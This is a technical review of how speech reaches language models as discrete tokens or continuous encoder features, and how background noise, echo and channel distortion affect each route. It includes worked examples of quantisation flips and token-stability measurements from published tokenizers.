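# Speech Input to Language Models in Noise: Discrete Tokens Compared with Continuous Features

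## How does speech reach a language model, and what counts as noise?

A speech language model is a language model that accepts speech as well as text. Voice assistants have long relied on a chain of three programs: a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text-only language model composes a reply, and a synthesiser turns the reply into sound. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models*, criticise this chain because the transcript drops pitch and tone of voice, every stage adds delay, and transcription errors corrupt whatever follows. A speech language model skips the transcript and takes in the sound itself, in numerical form.

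Speech reaches a language model as either discrete tokens or continuous features. Discrete tokens are whole numbers, each giving the position of an entry in a fixed list called the codebook, and the language model handles them much as it handles words. Continuous features are vectors of real numbers from a speech encoder, a neural network that turns a waveform into one vector per short slice of time. A small additional network, the adapter, resizes these vectors to fit the language model. Most recordings made outside a studio also contain other sounds or distortions, such as traffic, room echo or the thin sound of a phone line, and these reach the language model along with the words.

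A text tokenizer splits a sentence into word pieces, each with an index in the model's vocabulary, which may hold a hundred thousand entries or more. The model's first layer is a table with one vector per entry. The model looks up the vector for each index, and all later layers operate only on vectors. Speech must therefore also become a sequence of vectors, each the same length as those in the table, whether it enters as discrete tokens or continuous features.

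### From a waveform to fifty vectors

Both routes still use HuBERT, an encoder that Hsu, Bolte and colleagues introduced in *HuBERT* (2021). Its first seven layers are convolutional, and each slides a small filter along the signal. The first layer keeps only every fifth position and the other six keep every second one, so the sequence shrinks by a factor of 5 × 2⁶ = 320. One second of speech, sampled 16,000 times, becomes 50 vectors, one every 20 milliseconds. A stack of transformer layers, the type that language models are built from, then recomputes each vector from all the others. The large version of HuBERT has 24 of these layers, and each output vector has 1,024 numbers.

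Each output vector from that last stage depends on the whole recording, so a slammed door can alter the vectors for words spoken before or after the slam.

Hsu and colleagues trained HuBERT on audiobook recordings without transcripts. They sorted short frames of audio into clusters of similar sound, hid stretches of each recording from the network, and trained it to predict the cluster of every hidden frame. This is called self-supervised learning because the labels come from the audio itself. WavLM, a later encoder of the same family, was also trained on a task that Cui and colleagues describe as speech denoising. The other common encoder is the front half of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which was trained with transcripts.

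### The token route

*Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same encoders, HuBERT-Large and WavLM-Large, for both discrete tokens and continuous features, so its set-up is a convenient one to follow.

To produce tokens, Wang and colleagues began with k-means, an old clustering algorithm. Given a large sample of encoder vectors, k-means places a chosen number of centre points, in this case 2,000, so that each vector lies close to one of them. The tokenizer then replaces each new vector with the number of its nearest centre, a step called quantisation. A sound that lasts longer than 20 milliseconds usually yields the same number several times in a row, so a fragment of speech might become 417 417 417 88 88 1203 (the numbers are invented).

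They then merged repeats, which turns that fragment into 417 88 1203. This step loses the duration of each sound, but it shortened the input and improved recognition. With WavLM-Large on clean read speech, the share of wrong words fell from 4.91% to 4.62%. Finally they applied byte-pair encoding, which text tokenizers also use. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in the training data, gives that pair its own number, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size, here 6,000. If 417 is very often followed by 88, the pair becomes one unit. After both steps the sequence has 30% to 60% of its original length, so the 50 vectors for our second of speech become roughly 15 to 30 units.

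Those 6,000 units become entries in the language model's vocabulary, alongside the word pieces. Each one gets its own row in the table of vectors, and training on speech tasks sets the values in that row. The language model then processes speech units the same way it processes word pieces.

### The continuous route

Wang and colleagues kept the 50 vectors and joined each pair of neighbours end to end, giving 25 vectors of 2,048 numbers. This halves the length of the input without discarding any numbers, but when they joined three vectors at a time, the error rate began to climb sharply. Their adapter is a single linear layer, one matrix multiplication, that converts the joined vectors to the width of the language model.

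The resulting vectors go directly into the sequence where the vectors of word pieces would otherwise be. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes how a small open model does this. The prompt contains a run of placeholder tokens, one per encoder frame, and the program overwrites each placeholder's vector with the adapter's output. The incoming speech requires no lookup and no new vocabulary entries.

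The two routes produce sequences of similar length, with 15 to 30 units a second on the token route and 25 vectors a second on the continuous route in this set-up. But on the token route the language model receives one of only 6,000 vectors at each speech position, while on the continuous route it can receive any vector the encoder and adapter produce, including vectors unlike any in its training.

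### Three kinds of speech token

One way to make tokens is to apply k-means clustering to the outputs of a self-supervised encoder. This needs no transcripts, and the tokens follow the sequence of speech sounds fairly closely. In *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge that such tokens preserve what was said but carry little about speaker identity and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). They therefore suit speech understanding but are not enough on their own for a system that must also talk.

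A quantiser trained on transcription starts from a speech recogniser instead. Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024), in *GLM-4-Voice*, inserted two layers in the middle of Whisper's encoder. The first averages neighbouring frames, which reduces the rate to 12.5 a second, and the second replaces each average with the nearest entry of a codebook. They then continued training the whole recogniser to transcribe. The layers after the codebook receive speech only as codebook entries, so training pushes those entries towards the distinctions needed to tell words apart. The codebook has 16,384 entries according to *Scaling Speech-Text Pre-training with Synthetic Interleaved Data* (2024), which introduced the tokenizer.

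Very little seems to get lost this way in good conditions. LibriSpeech is a collection of read audiobooks, which are relatively easy to recognise. On its easier test set, the recogniser with the codebook got 2.10% of words wrong and the original Whisper got 2.50%; on the harder set, the codebook version got 4.90% wrong and Whisper 4.53%. The comparison somewhat favours the codebook, because Zeng and colleagues had fine-tuned their version on LibriSpeech's training data.

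The CosyVoice family of speech synthesisers applies the same idea. In *CosyVoice* (2024), the codebook sits after the sixth encoder layer of a recogniser and has 4,096 entries. For *CosyVoice 3*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the quantiser on emotion recognition, language identification and sound-event detection as well as transcription, with about 530,000 hours of audio. Instead of using a learned codebook, this quantiser reduces each vector to a few dimensions, rounds each dimension to a whole number between −K and K, and encodes the result as a number in base 2K + 1. With K = 1 and eight dimensions, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible tokens, the size of the CosyVoice 3 vocabulary. Many 2026 systems also use this method, called finite scalar quantisation.

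Speech tokenizers trade off the number of tokens per second against the number of distinct tokens, or codes. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) halved the rate from 25 to 12.5 tokens per second while keeping 6,561 codes, and the error on English recordings from Common Voice, a crowd-sourced collection, rose from 13.07% to 15.40%. Increasing the number of codes to 59,049 at the slower rate lowered the error to 12.52%, slightly below the original.

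Codec tokens come instead from audio compression. An encoder, a quantiser and a decoder are trained together so that the decoder can rebuild the original sound from the tokens. One codebook is too coarse for this, so codecs use several in sequence, a method called residual vector quantisation. The first codebook's nearest entry approximates the encoder's output vector, and each later codebook encodes the difference that remains. For a one-dimensional example, suppose the value is 7.3 and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10. The nearest entry is 5, which leaves 2.3. If the second codebook contains −2, 0 and 2, the nearest entry is 2, which leaves 0.3.

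Each frame then has several tokens, often eight. Lu and colleagues calculate that ten seconds of speech becomes 125 frames and 1,000 tokens in Mimi, the codec of the dialogue model Moshi, which runs at 12.5 frames a second. Some systems place all the tokens one after another. Others look up a vector for each of a frame's eight tokens and add them, so the language model still takes one step per frame.

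What a codec token represents depends on which codebook in the stack it comes from. In an ordinary codec, no single codebook captures the words. *DC-Spin* (2024) found that tokens from the first codebook of audio codecs gave the worst transcription of all the tokenizers it compared, because the speech content had spread across the other codebooks. Newer codecs such as Mimi and SpeechTokenizer try to fix this by training the first codebook to imitate a self-supervised encoder (WavLM and HuBERT respectively) and leaving the acoustic detail to the rest. This blurs the distinction between codec tokens and the two types built for meaning, or semantic tokens. *Speech-Omni-Lite* (2026) also mixes types. Its tokenizer starts from HuBERT-Large, as a k-means tokenizer might, but its quantiser is trained on phoneme labels, the written-out speech sounds of each recording.

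### Which systems use which route

Both routes are in use in systems from 2026. On the continuous side, Alibaba's Qwen team describes its audio encoder in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents NVIDIA's Audex, which projects Whisper-type features through a two-layer adapter. Naver's model in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) does the same.

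On the token side, Meituan's *LongCat-Next* (2026) represents text, images and sound as discrete tokens. Its language model learns the embeddings for speech tokens from random starting values during joint training, rather than reusing the quantiser's vectors. The conversational module in *SoulX-Duplug* (2026) uses a streaming form of the GLM-4-Voice tokenizer. For every 160 milliseconds of new speech, the tokenizer has access to 960 milliseconds of past audio and 40 milliseconds of future audio. *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the same name that can take in speech while producing it and, like Moshi, uses codec tokens. According to *DyaPlex* (2026), which builds on it, PersonaPlex sums 17 vectors per frame, enough for one text stream and eight codebooks for each of the two speakers.

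| System | Input route | Encoder or tokenizer | Input rate per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni | continuous | own encoder, trained from scratch | 6.25 vectors |
| Audex | continuous | Whisper-type encoder | 25 vectors |
| HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni | continuous | Whisper-type encoder, frozen | 25 vectors |
| LongCat-Next | discrete | Whisper encoder, stacked codebooks | 12.5 frames of 8 tokens |
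| PersonaPlex | discrete | Mimi codec | 12.5 frames of 8 tokens for the user's voice |
| SoulX-Duplug | discrete | GLM-4-Voice tokenizer | 12.5 tokens |
| Speech-Omni-Lite | discrete | HuBERT-Large with a quantiser | 12.5 tokens |

A system described as using tokens may still take continuous speech input. The Qwen team calls its encoder's outputs "audio tokens", but its description of the input side includes no quantiser, and *OmniACBench* (2026) classes the encoder of the preceding version, Qwen3-Omni, as continuous. All three continuous systems in the table also produce speech as discrete tokens, for which Audex has 65,536 extra vocabulary entries, so a statement that a model "uses speech tokens" may refer only to its output.

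### Noise, echo and channel distortion

Researchers usually separate three ways in which a recording can go bad, and the differences between them are physical.

Additive noise is sound from another source that reaches the microphone at the same time as the voice. Each sample of the recording is the speech sample plus a noise sample. Fan noise is a mild case because it is steady and unlike speech. Other people's voices are harder to handle because an encoder built to represent speech will represent theirs too.

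Reverberation is the speaker's own voice reaching the microphone again as repeated echoes off walls and furniture, so "noise" is a slightly odd word for it. Each sample of the recording is a weighted sum of the current speech sample and many earlier ones. The list of weights is called the room impulse response, and it is in effect what the microphone would record if somebody burst a balloon in the room. Acousticians describe its length by the time the sound takes to fall by 60 decibels. If that takes 0.6 seconds and a syllable lasts about 0.2, the echoes of one syllable overlap the next two or three.

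Channel distortion is a change to the signal introduced by recording or transmission. A traditional phone line cuts off everything above roughly 3,400 hertz, which removes much of what distinguishes "s" from "f". Cheap microphones pick up some frequencies more strongly than others, and lossy compression discards detail. Too high an input level flattens the loudest peaks, which is called clipping.

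A real call from a car involves all of these at once. In experiments, researchers mostly start from clean recordings and add the damage themselves, which gives them a clean version for comparison and an exact transcript. Kong and colleagues made training data this way, using real background noise and measured room impulse responses from a public noise-suppression contest, and kept the original transcript as the correct answer. Simulated damage misses some effects of real conditions, such as speakers raising their voices in a loud room.

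What counts as noise also depends on the task. When Audex transcribes speech, background sound makes the task harder, but when it answers questions such as where a conversation is probably taking place, it needs that sound as evidence. A representation that removed all background sound would do well at transcription but fail at questions about location.

For additive noise the standard measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, in decibels:

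SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power ÷ noise power)

Power is the average of the squared samples. At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, since 10 log₁₀ 100 = 20, and a listener would find the noise noticeable but harmless. At 10 dB the ratio is 10. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and at negative values the noise is stronger. Researchers make a test recording at a chosen SNR by multiplying the noise by a constant before adding it to the speech. If the speech has power 0.01 and the noise 0.04, a 10 dB mixture needs noise of power 0.001, one fortieth of its original power, so every noise sample is multiplied by √(1/40), or about 0.16.

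An SNR is an average over a recording, so a file at 10 dB can contain a murmured word at 0 dB. If half the file is silence and the experimenter includes it when measuring speech power, the reported SNR is 3 dB lower than for the spoken part alone. SNR also doesn't describe the type of noise, and it doesn't apply to reverberation or channel distortion. Two experiments "at 5 dB" are comparable only if they used similar noise and measured power in the same way.

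### Two ways of counting the damage

Word error rate, WER, compares a transcript with the words actually spoken. A program finds the cheapest way to turn one into the other by substituting, deleting and inserting words, and then

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words spoken

Suppose someone says "turn left here" and the system writes "please turn it left over here now". All three spoken words are present, but the four insertions make the WER 4 ÷ 3, or 133%. Deletions and substitutions alone can't push the rate above 100%, because they can't outnumber the spoken words, but there is no such limit on insertions. This matters in noise because a language model can produce fluent sentences where nobody spoke, and a handful of such cases can dominate an average.

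WER also counts differences that don't change the meaning as errors. *The Problem with Word Error Rate*, by the speech recognition company Speechmatics, gives an example in which "I am" for "I'm" and "5 year old" for "five-year-old" produce a WER of 125%. Careful evaluations first convert the transcript and the reference to the same spelling convention. For Chinese, researchers count characters instead of words.

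Unit edit distance (UED) applies the same calculation to tokens. The tokenizer processes a clean recording and a degraded version of it. UED is the number of edits needed to turn the clean token sequence into the degraded one, divided by the length of the clean sequence. It requires no transcript or language model, so it isolates the effect of the degradation on the tokenizer.

A UED figure means little unless the reader knows whether repeated tokens were merged before it was calculated. Suppose ten frames of clean speech give the tokens 12 12 12 40 40 7 7 7 7 31, and noise changes two of them, giving 12 12 15 40 40 7 7 9 7 31. Two substitutions in ten tokens make a UED of 20%. Wang and colleagues merge repeats before the tokens reach the language model, which here turns the clean sequence into 12 40 7 31 and the noisy one into 12 15 40 7 9 7 31. The same two altered frames now produce three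 insertions against four original tokens, a UED of 75%.

UED also gives every change the same weight. Replacing a token with one for nearly the same sound counts as much as replacing a vowel with a burst of static, though the language model may well cope with the similar sound. A UED of zero means only that the noise changed no tokens, and the clean tokens may have been poor to begin with. Continuous features have no UED, because two vectors of real numbers from different recordings practically never match exactly. Researchers can measure the distance between the vectors, but it is not on the same scale as a count of edits. To compare the two routes, they have to feed each into a language model and score the output, usually by WER.

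If both routes use the same encoder, they receive the same fifty vectors for each second of noisy speech, all shifted somewhat from those the clean recording would have produced. Any difference in how noise affects the two routes therefore arises after the encoder.

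## Why might turning speech into tokens help or hurt in noise?

When speech is turned into tokens, a quantiser maps each encoder vector to a token, so a small disturbance to the vector either leaves the token unchanged or replaces it with a different one. With continuous features, a small disturbance slightly changes what the language model receives. Whether tokens help or hurt in noise depends largely on how often the token changes and how much harm a changed token does.

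### When a shift changes the token

Write h for the encoder's vector for one frame and c₁, c₂, … for the codebook entries, which k-means calls centroids. The tokenizer chooses the nearest one:

token = the index j for which |h − c_j|² is smallest

Suppose the clean vector lies nearest to c_i, and noise shifts it by a vector d, to h + d. Centroid j becomes a better match than i when

|h + d − c_j|² < |h + d − c_i|²

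Multiplying out leaves |d|² on both sides, where it cancels. The rest rearranges to

d·(c_j − c_i) > ½ (|h − c_j|² − |h − c_i|²)

The left side measures how far the noise pushes the vector in the direction from the old centroid to the new one. The right side depends only on the clean vector and is large when c_j matched it much worse than c_i did. The token changes if any centroid in the codebook satisfies the inequality.

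Dividing both sides by the distance between the two centroids makes the right side the distance from h to the flat surface of points equally far from both centroids. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the formula in this form. A large shift of h parallel to the surface never crosses it, but a tiny shift toward it may.

Suppose the centroids are at 0 and 1 in one dimension and noise adds 0.05 to the feature, so the left side is 0.05. For a feature at 0.30, the right side is ½ (0.49 − 0.09) = 0.20, which is larger, so the token stays the same. For a feature at 0.48, the right side is ½ (0.2704 − 0.2304) = 0.02, which is smaller, so the token changes from the one for 0 to the one for 1. The continuous feature moves by 0.05 in both cases, to 0.35 and 0.53.

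Quantisation can leave the average disturbance from noise unchanged, even though most tokens stay the same. In the simplest case, there is a centroid at every whole number and the features are spread evenly between them. A shift of 0.05 then flips 5% of the tokens, and each flip moves the quantised value by 1. The average movement is therefore 0.05, the same as for the continuous features, but it is concentrated in one frame in twenty. If large errors do disproportionate harm, tokens are worse, because their mean squared movement is 0.05, compared with 0.0025 for the continuous features. But a language model may find it easy to work around one wrong token among nineteen correct ones.

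Real features are spread unevenly, and k-means places centroids where the vectors are dense. If speech sounds form tight clusters, the boundaries between tokens run through regions with few vectors, so noise flips fewer tokens. Frames where one sound glides into the next probably lie closer to a boundary, making their tokens more likely to flip.

When noise changes a token, the new token is usually a near neighbour of the original. Zheng, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness for Neural Speech Codecs*, added everyday background noise at 15 dB to 120 clean recordings and compared the tokens with and without noise from the first codebook of Encodec, a codec with 1,024 entries per codebook. The most common result was no change. When the token did change, the new entry was usually among the ten nearest to the clean vector. This should limit the harm if the language model has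 learned similar vectors for neighbouring entries, but the nearest-centroid rule does not ensure that it has.

### More codebook entries, more boundaries

If the centroids in the one-dimensional example sit half a unit apart, there are twice as many boundaries, so the same shift flips 10% of tokens instead of 5%. Each flip moves the value by only 0.5, so unit edit distance can double while the average movement stays the same. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose *StableToken* tokenizer corrects flips by voting among several quantisers, also note that a larger vocabulary makes tokens harder to keep stable.

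Codecs with stacked codebooks have a further weakness, because a changed token in one codebook changes the remainder that the next one encodes. Codebooks with entries 0, 5, 10 and −2, 0, 2 encode the earlier example value, 7.3, as 5 and then 2. If noise raises the value to 7.6, the nearest first entry is 10, which leaves a remainder of −2.4, so the second entry becomes −2. Both tokens change, although their sum moves only from 7 to 8. Zheng and colleagues describe shifts accumulating through the stack this way, and Song and colleagues measured more token change when they counted more of a codec's codebooks.

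### How merging magnifies a flip

Merging repeated tokens can increase the effect of a single changed token, and byte-pair encoding can increase it further. Suppose five frames give the tokens 54 54 88 88 3, and noise changes the second token to 12. Suppose also that 88 follows 54 often enough that byte-pair encoding has made the pair a single unit, numbered 900 here.

| Stage | Clean | One frame changed | Edits | Unit edit distance |
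|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw tokens | 54 54 88 88 3 | 54 12 88 88 3 | 1 | 20% |
| Repeats merged | 54 88 3 | 54 12 88 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Byte-pair units | 900 3 | 54 12 88 3 | 3 | 150% |

In the last row, the 12 separates 54 from 88, so the unit 900 does not form and three units appear in its place. The damage could spread further if 88 and 3 were also a common pair.

Merging can also hide a flip that slightly shifts the boundary between two sounds. If the noise had changed the second frame to 88 instead of 12, the raw sequence would have been 54 88 88 88 3, which merges to 54 88 3, the same as in the clean recording.

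The net effect depends on how long the runs of identical tokens are. *A Comparative Study of Discrete Speech Tokens for Semantic-Related Tasks* (2024) reports that audiobook speech has 50 tokens a second after k-means, 36.5 after merging repeats and 20.2 after byte-pair encoding. A run lasts 1.4 frames on average, so at least 60% of runs must be a single frame long. A flip in a single-frame run usually just replaces one token with another, so merging repeats probably magnifies noise less than the example suggests. Byte-pair encoding is more worrying because each final unit covers about two and a half frames, and a change in any of them can alter the unit.

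Noise can also break up runs of repeated tokens. Park, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) call this pattern "explosion" in *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens*, which compares clean and noisy speech across 13 codecs and tokenizers. It was most frequent in codecs with stacked codebooks under recorded everyday noise, and otherwise appeared almost only in the one purely semantic tokenizer they tested. Codecs with a single codebook did not show it, though their token statistics shifted in other ways.

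Broken units are likely to be rarer ones, and the language model will have been trained on fewer examples of them. In a large English collection, the least frequent fifth of Wang and colleagues' 6,000 byte-pair units made up only 5% of all occurrences. Removing a tenth of these under-trained units left the word error rate on clean audiobooks roughly unchanged. Clean speech seldom needs these units, though, and noisy speech may need them more often.

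### The case for tokens: they discard what doesn't matter

A recording carries information about the words, the speaker's voice, the room and the microphone, and for most purposes a language model needs only the words. A token can hold only limited information, so a quantiser that keeps the distinctions between speech sounds must drop much of the rest. If noise mostly affects what the quantiser drops, the tokens will barely change.

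The best-known evidence comes from Nguyen, Sagot and Dupoux (2022), in *Are discrete units necessary for Spoken Language Modeling?* They trained language models on audiobooks without any text. An encoder produced 100 vectors a second, and they either kept these vectors or replaced each with one of 50 k-means tokens. They then hid stretches of the input and trained a transformer to predict what was missing. One test pairs a real word with a similar invented one, such as "brick" and "blick", and counts how often the model gives the real word the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

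The model scored 80.0% when tokens were both its input and its prediction target. With continuous vectors in both roles, its best score was 60.6%, which rose to 67.8% when the researchers took the input from an earlier layer of the encoder. They concluded that discretisation is essential for this kind of learning.

They also tried continuous input with discrete targets, which is closer to a speech language model that answers in text, since text is already discrete. It scored only about 60% at first, because the input and target came from the same encoder layer, which made the prediction task too easy and led the model to overfit. With input from the earlier layer, it reached 77.2%, not far behind the all-token model. The experiment therefore strongly supports discrete targets but gives much weaker support for discrete input. *Generative Spoken Language Model based on continuous word-sized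 audio tokens* (2023) later presented a model that learns from sound using continuous, word-sized units, with no clustering step.

To find out what the tokens had discarded, Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell 40 speakers apart. Its accuracy was 98% with continuous features, 34% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, and 68% with 2,000 tokens. The pattern was similar for HuBERT features, with 99.6% accuracy for continuous features and 73% for 2,000 tokens. Tokens from a vocabulary of thousands therefore still contain a good deal of information about the speaker, and presumably about the recording too.

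The quantiser also discarded some information that helps distinguish speech sounds. In a test of distinguishing similar sounds such as "aba" and "apa", continuous HuBERT features gave 4.2% errors, while the best set of tokens, with 200 entries, gave 7.6%. The loss of the speaker's identity suggests that a tokenizer might drop background noise as well, but the experiment used only clean speech, so it did not test that.

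The argument applies less well to codec tokens. *Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) compared the first-codebook tokens that the same speech sound received in two different sentences. For 14 of 15 sounds, the two sets of tokens differed more than chance would explain, and for several they hardly overlapped. Although Mimi's designers trained that codebook to carry meaning, it still keeps fine detail beyond the identity of the sound.

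### What happened with images

Tests of the same idea on pictures did include noise. In *Emergence of Machine Language*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained two neural networks on a game in which one describes a picture with a short string of symbols and the other uses the string to pick out the picture. They then trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits from either these strings or continuous features produced by a network of the same design. They used 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data and added noise only to the test images.

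| Training data used | Clean, symbols | Clean, features | Gaussian noise, symbols | Gaussian noise, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44.3% | 66.3% | 40.7% | 11.3% |
| 5% | 84.3% | 89.5% | 78.3% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 94.0% | 97.1% | 91.4% | 84.1% |

The classifier was more accurate with the continuous features on clean images and with the symbols on noisy ones. With 1% of the data, noise reduced its accuracy with the features almost to chance. The symbols were also more accurate under salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, with 73.7% against 59.4% at the largest training size. But their lead under Gaussian noise shrank from 29 percentage points to 7 as the training data grew, and the experiment used at most a tenth of the data. Handwritten digits are also among the easiest images to recognize.

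In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) replaced patches of ImageNet photographs with entries from a codebook of 1,024 and argued that these tokens do not change under small perturbations. By the boundary rule, that is true for a patch well inside its cell but not for one near the edge.

Using tokens alone raised a base-size model's accuracy on sketches from 28.6% to 39.1%. Results were mixed on photographs with synthetic damage such as noise, blur and compression, measured by a composite error score in which lower is better. For a base-size model trained with little data augmentation (random alteration of the training images), tokens alone cut the error from 88.7 to 74.8. With strong augmentation, they raised it from 53.5 to 55.2 for the same size of model and from 62.0 to 66.8 for a smaller one. Tokens helped again when the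 base-size model had first trained on a much larger image collection, cutting the error from 49.6 to 45.9. Giving the model both tokens and pixels produced lower error than either alone in each of these strongly augmented cases.

These results fit the idea that tokens help most where training has not already taught the model to ignore the damage, although the gain after training on the larger collection fits less well. The error score did not rise steadily with codebook size. It was 58.6 with 1,024 entries, 57.3 with 4,096 and 57.9 with 8,192.

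### The case against: a token can't know more than the feature

The tokenizer computes each token from the encoder's vector and nothing else. A model given the vector could apply the nearest-centroid rule itself and then proceed exactly as the token model does, so the vector must be at least as useful to an ideal model. Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, write as

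I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Tokens are a function of the continuous features, so they cannot carry more information about the spoken words than the features do, whatever the function or the noise. Information here means mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Merging repeats and byte-pair encoding are further functions of the tokens, so they cannot add information either.

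Discrete tokens have plenty of capacity for the words, so the loss need not come from a shortage of bits. A codebook of V entries needs log₂ V bits per token, rounded up (*Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens*, 2025), so 2,000 entries need 11 bits per token, or 550 bits a second at 50 tokens a second. Park and colleagues cite Claude Shannon's estimate that printed English carries about one bit per letter, so someone speaking three five-letter words a second produces roughly 15 bits of text a second. Continuous features take up far more space, at 32 bits for each of 1,024 numbers, but Wang and colleagues point out that much of this is redundant, so the 99.9% saving in storage does not mean a 99.9% loss of information.

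The more serious loss in noise is information about how certain each token assignment was. With centroids at 0 and 1, features at 0.53 and 0.98 both become the token for 1, although 0.53 is almost halfway between the centroids. A model that receives the continuous features can treat the first frame as uncertain and rely on its neighbours, but a model that receives only the tokens cannot tell the two frames apart.

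The inequality assumes a model that makes perfect use of its input, and real models fall short of that. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It contains as much information as the original text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but anyone trying to learn its subject would much rather have the plain text. They therefore define information relative to a limited set of models, V:

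I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average prediction error, measured as negative log-probability, that any model in V can reach when it sees X. H_V(Y) is the lowest such error without X. If V contains every possible model, the score H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality holds. If V is limited, processing X can raise the score. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable.

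Tokens can therefore beat continuous features from the same encoder only by being easier to learn from. Wang and colleagues found signs of this on clean speech. Their models needed 4 to 5 passes through the training data to learn from tokens and 10 to 15 to learn from continuous features. With WavLM-Large and an 8-billion-parameter language model, the error rate for transcribing individual speech sounds was 7.0% with tokens and 10.4% with continuous features. The features contained all the information in the tokens, so the model given the features must have left some useful information unused.

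Tokens may also help in noise when a model has trained only on clean speech. Even a wrong token comes from the vocabulary the model trained on, whereas noise may shift a continuous vector away from anything in its training data. This advantage should fade once training includes noisy speech.

### What each argument predicts

If tokens help mainly by discarding irrelevant detail, mild noise should hardly change the token sequence. Systems fed tokens should then lose less accuracy between clean and noisy speech than systems fed continuous features from the same encoder. Small codebooks should do better than large ones, and tokenizers built to keep only the words should do better than codecs.

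If flips at the boundaries matter more, tokens should change even at noise levels that a listener barely notices, and the accuracy advantage of continuous features should grow with the noise. Large and stacked codebooks should be affected most. A tokenizer whose tokens flip less often should recover much of the lost accuracy without any change to the language model's design.

By the data-processing inequality, tokens computed from an encoder's features cannot carry more information about the speech than the features do, so extra information cannot explain a win for tokens over those features. If tokens win because they are easier to learn from, their advantage should shrink as the language model gets larger and its training includes more noisy speech, until continuous features match or beat them. This reasoning applies only when the tokens and features come from the same encoder. A tokenizer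 whose encoder has had extra training on noisy speech can beat an ordinary encoder's features without any help from quantisation.

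## How much do speech tokens change when the recording is degraded?

If quantisation filtered out noise, a mildly noisy recording would give nearly the same tokens as a clean one. Song and colleagues tested this on other groups' released tokenizers. They took speech from FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud in about a hundred languages, degraded it in six ways, and measured the unit edit distance (UED) between the clean and degraded token sequences.

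Three of the disturbances were artificial noise. Song and colleagues added Gaussian noise, which sounds like radio static and has equal power at all frequencies, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB. They also added pink noise (22 dB) and brown noise (16 dB), which have progressively more of their power at low frequencies. Two more disturbances were sets of recorded everyday sounds, both at 16 dB. The last was bit crushing, which rounds each audio sample to 10 bits, or 1,024 possible values. They chose levels at which a listener could still follow the speech easily. Even at 16 dB, the speech has 40 times the power of the noise.

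| Tokenizer | Codebooks | Entries in each | Frames per second | Gaussian noise | Everyday sounds | Bit crushing | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT with k-means | 1 | 500 | 50 | 26.4% | 18.5% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| NAST | 1 | 200 | 50 | 18.7% | 18.7% | 15.0% | 17.1% |
| R-Spin | 1 | 2,048 | 50 | 21.6% | 15.1% | 15.0% | 16.5% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 1 | 1,024 | 50 | 37.4% | 22.3% | 21.4% | 26.7% |
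| SpeechTokenizer | 3 | 1,024 | 50 | 55.7% | 33.2% | 35.3% | 45.4% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 8 | 1,024 | 50 | 72.7% | 48.4% | 54.0% | 62.1% |
| X-Codec | 1 | 1,024 | 50 | 53.5% | 27.8% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| X-Codec | 3 | 1,024 | 50 | 71.8% | 41.3% | 50.3% | 53.9% |
| X-Codec | 8 | 1,024 | 50 | 84.5% | 59.9% | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| Mimi | 8 | 2,048 | 12.5 | 72.7% | 41.7% | 43.6% | 53.4% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 1 | 16,384 | 12.5 | 42.4% | 27.7% | 25.5% | 31.1% |
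| S3 Tokenizer (CosyVoice) | 1 | 4,096 | 25 | 35.4% | 23.9% | 20.6% | 26.2% |
| S3 Tokenizer (CosyVoice) | 1 | 4,096 | 50 | 46.1% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 33.1% |
| CosyVoice2 | 1 | 6,561 | 25 | 54.7% | 31.8% | 30.9% | 38.7% |

Mild noise changed, on average, a fifth of the tokens from HuBERT with 500 k-means clusters. Tokenizers whose quantiser was trained on transcription, the kind used in GLM-4-Voice and CosyVoice, changed between 26% and 39% of their tokens. NAST and R-Spin, which were trained to give the same tokens for clean and noisy speech, changed the fewest, but still changed about one in six. The boundary argument predicts such changes.

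The kind of noise mattered more than its strength. Gaussian noise at 25 dB SNR has an eighth of the power of everyday noise at 16 dB, but it changed more tokens for every tokenizer in the table except NAST, where the two were equal. Speech has little energy at high frequencies, so Gaussian noise can mask it there while barely affecting the SNR, which is an average over all frequencies. Everyday sounds such as a dog barking are also intermittent, so they probably leave many frames almost unchanged.

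Bit crushing shows that even a small disturbance can change many tokens. If the speech has an average level of 5% of the maximum, its power is 0.0025. Rounding to 1,024 levels between −1 and 1 puts the steps about 0.002 apart and adds an error with a power of roughly 0.002² ÷ 12, or 0.0000003. The SNR is then about 39 dB, far higher than with any of the added noises, but bit crushing still changed 18% of HuBERT's tokens and 31% of CosyVoice2's.

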